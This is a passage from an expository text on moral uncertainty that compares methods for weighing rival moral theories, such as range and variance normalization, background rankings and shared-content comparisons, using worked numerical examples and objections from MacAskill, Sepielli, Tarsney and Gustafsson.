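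The rules that come out of the two arguments can be compared on the six-option case.

| What the rule equalizes | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ | Factor by which T₂ is stretched | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | A or B |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.73 | D |
| Average deviation from the median | 0.5 | 0.17 | 3 | D |
| Average gap between two options | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.8 | D |

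Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance is best, because it is the only rule that both arguments support and it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each. This answers Sepielli, who saw no particularly good reason to prefer any one rule, but not conclusively, since someone who measures distance by the largest difference can still defend the range. A collaborator on the project writes in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because it produced no clear winner.

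### Splitting an option

Variance also depends on how we count the options, as an example from MacAskill and colleagues shows.

| Option | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. Suppose the person notices that there are two morally equivalent ways of doing D, such as flicking a switch left or right. If we list them as separate options, the variance rises to 59.2 on T₁ and 66.2 on T₂, so T₂ has to be compressed relative to T₁. A person with a credence of 0.61 in T₂ should then choose A, though they should choose D if it counts as one option. PEMT avoids this problem because repeating a value doesn't change the range.

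We can fix this by giving each option a size, using what mathematicians call a *measure*. The sizes add up to 1, and when we divide an option, the sizes of its parts add up to its original size. We then weight each option by its size when calculating the mean and variance. If A, B, C and D each have a size of 1/4, the two ways of doing D might get 1/8 each, and both variances stay at 54.

A measure also lets us normalize some theories that have no best option. If the options have values 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the measure assigns them sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the mean and variance are both 2. This works only if the sizes shrink fast enough relative to the growth in values. If the sizes stay the same but the values are 2, 4, 8 and so on, each option adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite.

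But we still have to decide what the sizes are. Splitting D makes no difference if we have already given it a size of 1/4, but if we start with five options of equal size, the two ways of doing D have a combined size of 2/5, and the variances are 59.2 and 66.2 after all. In the six-option case, we could give C and D a size of 1/4 each and the other four options 1/8 each. D's total then falls from 0.50 to 0.33, while A's stays at 0.45, so variance voting selects A or B, as PEMT does.

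Sophie's decision also depends on the measure if we normalize over all conceivable options. When a theory assigns every option one of two values, those values are at least two standard deviations apart. A 1% credence in absolutism therefore lowers the expected value of lying, relative to telling the truth, by at least 0.02. Saving four lives outweighs that only if the standard deviation of utilitarian value is less than about 200 lives. A measure that gave much weight to wars and pandemics could easily push the standard deviation above 200, and Sophie would again have to tell the murderer the truth.

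MacAskill and colleagues do not say which measure to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who prefer the broad form of the rule, propose the person's *fundamental prior*, the credences about options that the person would have before considering any evidence. Current credences would be worse, because the exchange rate between theories would change whenever the person learned something about the options they would face. The voting-power argument somewhat supports using probabilities of this kind, since a theory's influence depends on which choices are likely to come up.

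How far this answers the charge of arbitrariness depends on what determines the prior. Objective Bayesians think there are facts about which priors a person should have, which would at least narrow down the measure. For subjective Bayesians, a person's prior is just a fact about their psychology. On this view, two people with the same credences in the same moral theories, facing the same options, could be required to act differently because they began with different expectations about what they would be able to do.

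## The dispute since 2018 over whether normalization compares theories at all

Results of this kind show that Sepielli's complaint that PEMT is exogenous also applies to variance voting. In his 2018 chapter he asked instead for an *endogenous* solution, in which the comparison comes from the theories themselves.

### Looking for a comparison inside the theories

Sepielli's own 2009 attempt relied on what he called background rankings. Suppose someone is certain that (A) slightly raising the wages of unskilled workers is better than (B) buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat, and that B is far better than (C) paying for the cruel treatment of human beings. They don't know where buying factory-farmed meat belongs in this ranking. On one theory it is equivalent to A, because it slightly raises farm workers' wages. On the other it is equivalent to C, because cruelty to animals matters as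 much as cruelty to people.

Both theories contain the ranking of A, B and C, so the proposal treats the gaps between them as equally large on both theories. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth −100, buying the meat instead of the alternative gains 1 on the more permissive theory and loses 100 on the other. The person should buy it only if their credence in the more permissive theory is above about 0.99.

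Toby Ord and the philosopher Brian Hedden pointed out the flaw, which is that two theories can agree that one gap is a hundred times another without agreeing on how large either gap is. Treating such gaps as equal across the two theories leads to the contradiction that came up earlier with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, where the exchange rate depended on the age of the person saved.

In 2006 Jacob Ross suggested comparing theories through the values that underlie their rankings, such as pleasure, equality and justice. Sepielli considers this an improvement, but thinks two theories could agree even on what explains their rankings and still not be comparable.

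Sepielli's chapter ends the discussion with a different suggestion, that the moral theories people actually have in mind contain information about how their values compare with those of rival theories. Philosophers usually assume that they don't. He imagines a university student who learns about factory farming and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to human beings. She infers that factory farming might be very bad, not that cruelty to human beings might be less serious than she had thought. The theories she is unsure about therefore agree on how wrong cruelty to human beings is, and this comparison is already part of them. He suggests that philosophers overlook this because it makes no practical difference to anyone who is certain of a single theory.

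This explains why the student has no difficulty, but someone torn between Kantianism and utilitarianism may have no particular pair of versions in mind. Sepielli accepts that comparisons often seem impossible or too rough to be useful.

### The case against structural accounts

MacAskill and colleagues also deny that normalization shows how theories really compare. They call an account *structural* if it compares theories only by the shape of their value scales and ignores which options have which values. PEMT and variance normalization are structural accounts if someone offers them as true comparisons. A structural account allows only one comparison between any two theories, so it is refuted by a single case in which a person could reasonably believe in a different one.

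Their simplest case involves two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only human beings and one that counts all sentient creatures, with an animal's life worth half a human life. Only three worlds are possible in this case. The figures for equal variance follow from their figures.

| World | Humans only | All creatures, natural comparison | All creatures, equal range | All creatures, equal variance |
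|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentient creatures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 | 22 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 | 109 |

The theories disagree only about animals, so it is natural to give the 100 humans a value of 100 on both. On the all-creatures theory, broad PEMT reduces that value to 20, and equal variance reduces it to about 22, because the standard deviation is 216 on that theory and 47 on the other. Under either method, someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter only about a fifth as much as they had thought.

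The choice of comparison also affects decisions. On the natural comparison, a person with equal credence in the two theories should treat four animals as worth one human. Under broad PEMT the number is 12, and under equal variance it is about 11.

Structural accounts also misdescribe a person whose convictions fade. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Meursault, who decides that art has no value, then that other people give him no reasons to act, and finally that his own happiness is worthless. It seems natural for him to think less is at stake after each step. A structural account implies that whatever he still values becomes more important each time, until he gives up the last of it and the stakes drop to nothing.

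Another of their characters, Abel, doesn't know whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value. He is certain that if both do, the accomplishment in one option is worth twice the pleasure in another. He could reasonably keep that ratio when comparing a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only accomplishment. In their example, equalizing either range or variance forces him to treat the pleasure and the accomplishment as equally valuable.

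Beth, by contrast, is certain that pleasure and accomplishment could not be weighed against each other even if both had value. A structural account still gives her a precise exchange rate between the two single-value theories. A defender could restrict the account to comparable theories, but would then need a way to tell which theories are comparable, and the shape of the value scales can't show that.

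The last argument concerns *amplified* theories, which have the same rankings and ratios as another theory but more at stake. Suppose someone values a unit of welfare at 5 for family and friends and at 1 for strangers, and then becomes convinced that everyone's welfare counts equally. They might have decided that personal relationships add no value, so everyone's welfare counts for 1, a view MacAskill and colleagues call Benthamite utilitarianism. Or they might have decided that everyone stands in the kind of relationship that made family and friends special, so everyone's welfare counts for 5, which is kinship utilitarianism.

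The two views rank all options alike, but every gap between options is five times as large on kinship utilitarianism. Normalization is designed to remove such factors, so no structural account can distinguish the views. Yet the views differ on why saving a life is good. It is fitting to feel disappointed on learning that one's family is no more valuable than strangers, but to feel newly connected to strangers on learning that they are kin.

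Benthamite and kinship utilitarianism can also lead to different decisions. Suppose a person has a 20% credence in utilitarianism and an 80% credence in a view on which breaking a certain promise is wrong by 1 unit. Breaking it would give a stranger one unit of welfare. On the Benthamite version, the expected gain is 0.2, which is less than the expected loss of 0.8, so the person should keep the promise. On the kinship version, the expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the person should break it.

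### A universal scale and the place left for variance voting

If two theories can differ in amplification alone, the size of a gap must consist in something besides rankings and ratios. MacAskill and colleagues borrow an explanation from the metaphysics of mass. Comparativists hold that the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one object's being heavier than another. Absolutists hold that each object has a mass of its own, and that these masses explain the relations. Only absolutists can distinguish our world from one in which everything is twice as massive.

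MacAskill and colleagues are absolutists about choiceworthiness. They think it is a property that options have in themselves, so we can compare how choiceworthy an option would be if one theory were true with how choiceworthy it would be if another were true.

This explains what makes a comparison true, but not how anyone could discover it. They propose that we divide our credence among a theory's amplifications, using the same intuitions and arguments we use in the rest of ethics. Prioritarianism and utilitarianism might then be comparable, though we would be unsure of the rate. We can at least dismiss a version of prioritarianism on which an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism.

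Gustafsson objects that this only moves the arbitrariness from the exchange rates to the credences. The standard arguments for utilitarianism don't support any particular amplification of it, and he finds it hard to see what argument could. This is a serious problem for someone who knows prioritarianism only as a formula, because ruling out a factor of a million still leaves an enormous range. It is less serious for the person who changed their mind about strangers. If the simplicity of utilitarianism persuaded them, they have reason to favour the Benthamite version. If it seemed arbitrary to them who their kin are, they have reason to favour kinship utilitarianism.

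MacAskill and colleagues can reject structural comparisons and still use variance voting, because they use it only where there is no true comparison for it to misstate. When only some of a person's theories are comparable with each other, MacAskill and colleagues normalize each comparable group as a whole. The two forms of utilitarianism in the table would keep their common scale, on which 100 humans are worth 100. Only the variance of all the values on that scale, taken together, would have to match the variance of, say, an incomparable form of Kantianism.

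However, if there is a universal scale, variance voting is needed in fewer cases. MacAskill and colleagues first present utilitarianism and prioritarianism as a plausible case of incomparability, but a chapter later they suggest that we may just be unsure how the two compare. If that is true of most pairs of theories, we should usually calculate expected choiceworthiness over the possible exchange rates between them instead of equalizing their variance. They still allow that some theories may be incomparable, such as a moral theory that depends on absolutism about choiceworthiness and one that depends on comparativism.

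Which method applies can make a great difference, because comparable theories need not have equal influence on a decision. Suppose someone is unsure whether only people who already exist matter or future people matter too. On the natural comparison, both views assign the same value to the 7 billion people alive when MacAskill and colleagues were writing. The expected number of future people is at least in the tens of trillions, so even a small credence in the view that includes them determines almost every decision affecting the distant future.

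They accept this result. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It would have been absurd to treat destroying the planet as less bad just to keep that possibility from dominating the decision.

### Tarsney's comparison through shared content

Tarsney looks for comparisons that need no universal scale. His proposal is to compare theories through content they have in common, such as a good that both recognize. Clara is certain that pleasure has value, but unsure whether beauty does. Her credence is p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in one that values both. A hedon is a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that values both. Since Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, a hedon is worth the same on each theory, and the expected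 value of an option O is

EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) · aesthetons(O).

If p is 0.7, an option with 2 hedons and 10 aesthetons has an expected value of 5, and is better than one with 4 hedons and no beauty. A third theory can also make two others comparable. If Clara has some credence in a theory that values both pleasure and knowledge, she can use its exchange rate to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge.

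Two theories can value the same good, such as wellbeing, and still be hard to compare. Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a *sufficientarian* theory, on which benefits to people below some threshold of wellbeing count twice as much as benefits to people above it. It isn't obvious whether sufficientarianism gives more weight to the worse off than utilitarianism does, or less to the better off. Tarsney thinks we can usually tell from the reasons behind the theory. The worse off get more weight if the theory treats deprivation as an additional evil, and the better off get less if it holds that people who have enough can no longer demand equal concern from others.

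If the theory offers no such reasons, Tarsney suggests a rough comparison. Let r be the weight sufficientarianism gives the worse off divided by the weight utilitarianism gives them. This ratio is plausibly between 1 and 2. Suppose Simone has equal credence in the two theories and can give either 10 units of wellbeing to someone below the threshold or x units to someone above it. She should help the worse-off person if x is below about 13.3, and the better-off person if x is above 15. If x is between those figures, what she should do depends on r.

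MacAskill and colleagues doubt that the proposal explains why any comparison holds. They imagine someone who divides their credence equally among three theories:

- On T₁, one unit of pleasure is worth one unit of knowledge.
- On T₂, one unit of knowledge is worth one unit of beauty.
- On T₃, one unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure.

If each good had the same value on every theory, one unit of pleasure would be worth two. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by requiring the person to believe something that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the question, since sceptics deny that anyone needs beliefs about how theories compare.

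The reply is fair if the aim is to explain what makes comparisons true. Tarsney aims only to show that they are sometimes possible, and Clara's case is enough for that. He concedes that groups of comparable theories may be "few, small, and far between". He tentatively proposes that people should weigh theories against each other within such a group and use another procedure, perhaps a best guess, to decide between groups.

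### Gustafsson's sequential argument

Gustafsson raises a problem for procedures that do not compare theories. He defended My Favorite Theory with Olle Torpman in 2014, but rejects it in "Second Thoughts" because of a case that also counts against the narrow forms of PEMT and variance voting. The three offers described earlier show that these rules can lead to a guaranteed loss according to every theory. That example needs three theories, whereas Gustafsson's needs only two because the person's credences change.

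Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in each of T₁ and T₂. They know that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but don't know which one. Reading it will raise their credence in that theory to, say, 0.6. They will then have to choose between going up and going down, and the values of these options will depend on what they have learned.

| What the paper supports | Choice | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
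|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T₁ | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T₂ | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T₂ | Down | 4 | 4 |

With only two options, PEMT and variance voting both favour whichever theory is now more probable. They go up whether the paper supports T₁ or T₂.

Before they read the paper, the probability that it will support T₁, given that T₁ is true, is (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. On T₁, always going up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. The figures on T₂ are the same. Whichever theory is true, the person follows a plan with a lower expected value than one they could have followed. In general, if reading the paper raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε, always going up has an expected value of 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 0.25.

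Accepting all three offers guarantees a loss, but this doesn't, because going up turns out better if the paper supports the true theory. But here too each comparison stays within a single theory, so incomparability between theories is no defence.

A fixed exchange rate would prevent the problem, because no single rate allows going up in both cases. Let one unit on T₂ count for w units on T₁. If the paper supports T₁, going up afterward requires 0.6 > 0.4 × 3w, so w must be below 0.5. If it supports T₂, going up afterward requires 0.6w > 0.4 × 3, so w must be above 2.

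One might object that the example is artificial because the person's options depend on which argument the paper contains. Gustafsson answers with a case in which a chance event, independent of the paper, determines the options. Whichever way the event turns out, going down has a value of 6 on both theories, and going up has a value of 7 on one theory and 1 on the other. Following the more probable theory each time has an expected value of 5 + 3ε on both theories, or 5.3 with the credences above, whereas always going down has a value of 6.

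Another reply is to choose a plan before reading the paper and stick to it. Normalizing over whole plans does favour always going down. Gustafsson objects that the person would then ignore new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the moment of planning special. What they should do if the paper supports T₁ would also depend on options they would have had if it had supported T₂, which are no longer open to them.

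Broad variance voting avoids the problem in another way, by normalizing over all conceivable options, which keeps the rate fixed. To do this for theories without limits on value, it needs a measure, and the economist Marcus Pivato has complained that its proponents never justify the one they use. Gustafsson agrees and adds that if the measure reflects the person's fundamental prior, what they should do now depends on their past credences. This objection is less damaging if the prior is hypothetical, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take it to be.

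Gustafsson thinks no method can do better without comparing theories. Suppose a person faces only the choice that follows when the paper supports T₁. Without a comparison, we know only that two theories disagree and that one is somewhat more probable, so it is hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more probable one. If options that are no longer available make no difference, the person should do the same after reading the paper, and so ends up with the inferior plan. Broad variance voting escapes this argument because its result also depends on the value each theory assigns to all the other conceivable options.

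He concludes that maximizing expected moral value might still be the best approach even if the exchange rates are arbitrary, provided they never change. That is a reason to adopt some fixed rate, but not to prefer the one that equal variance would give. He also leaves open the possibility that it is irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory.
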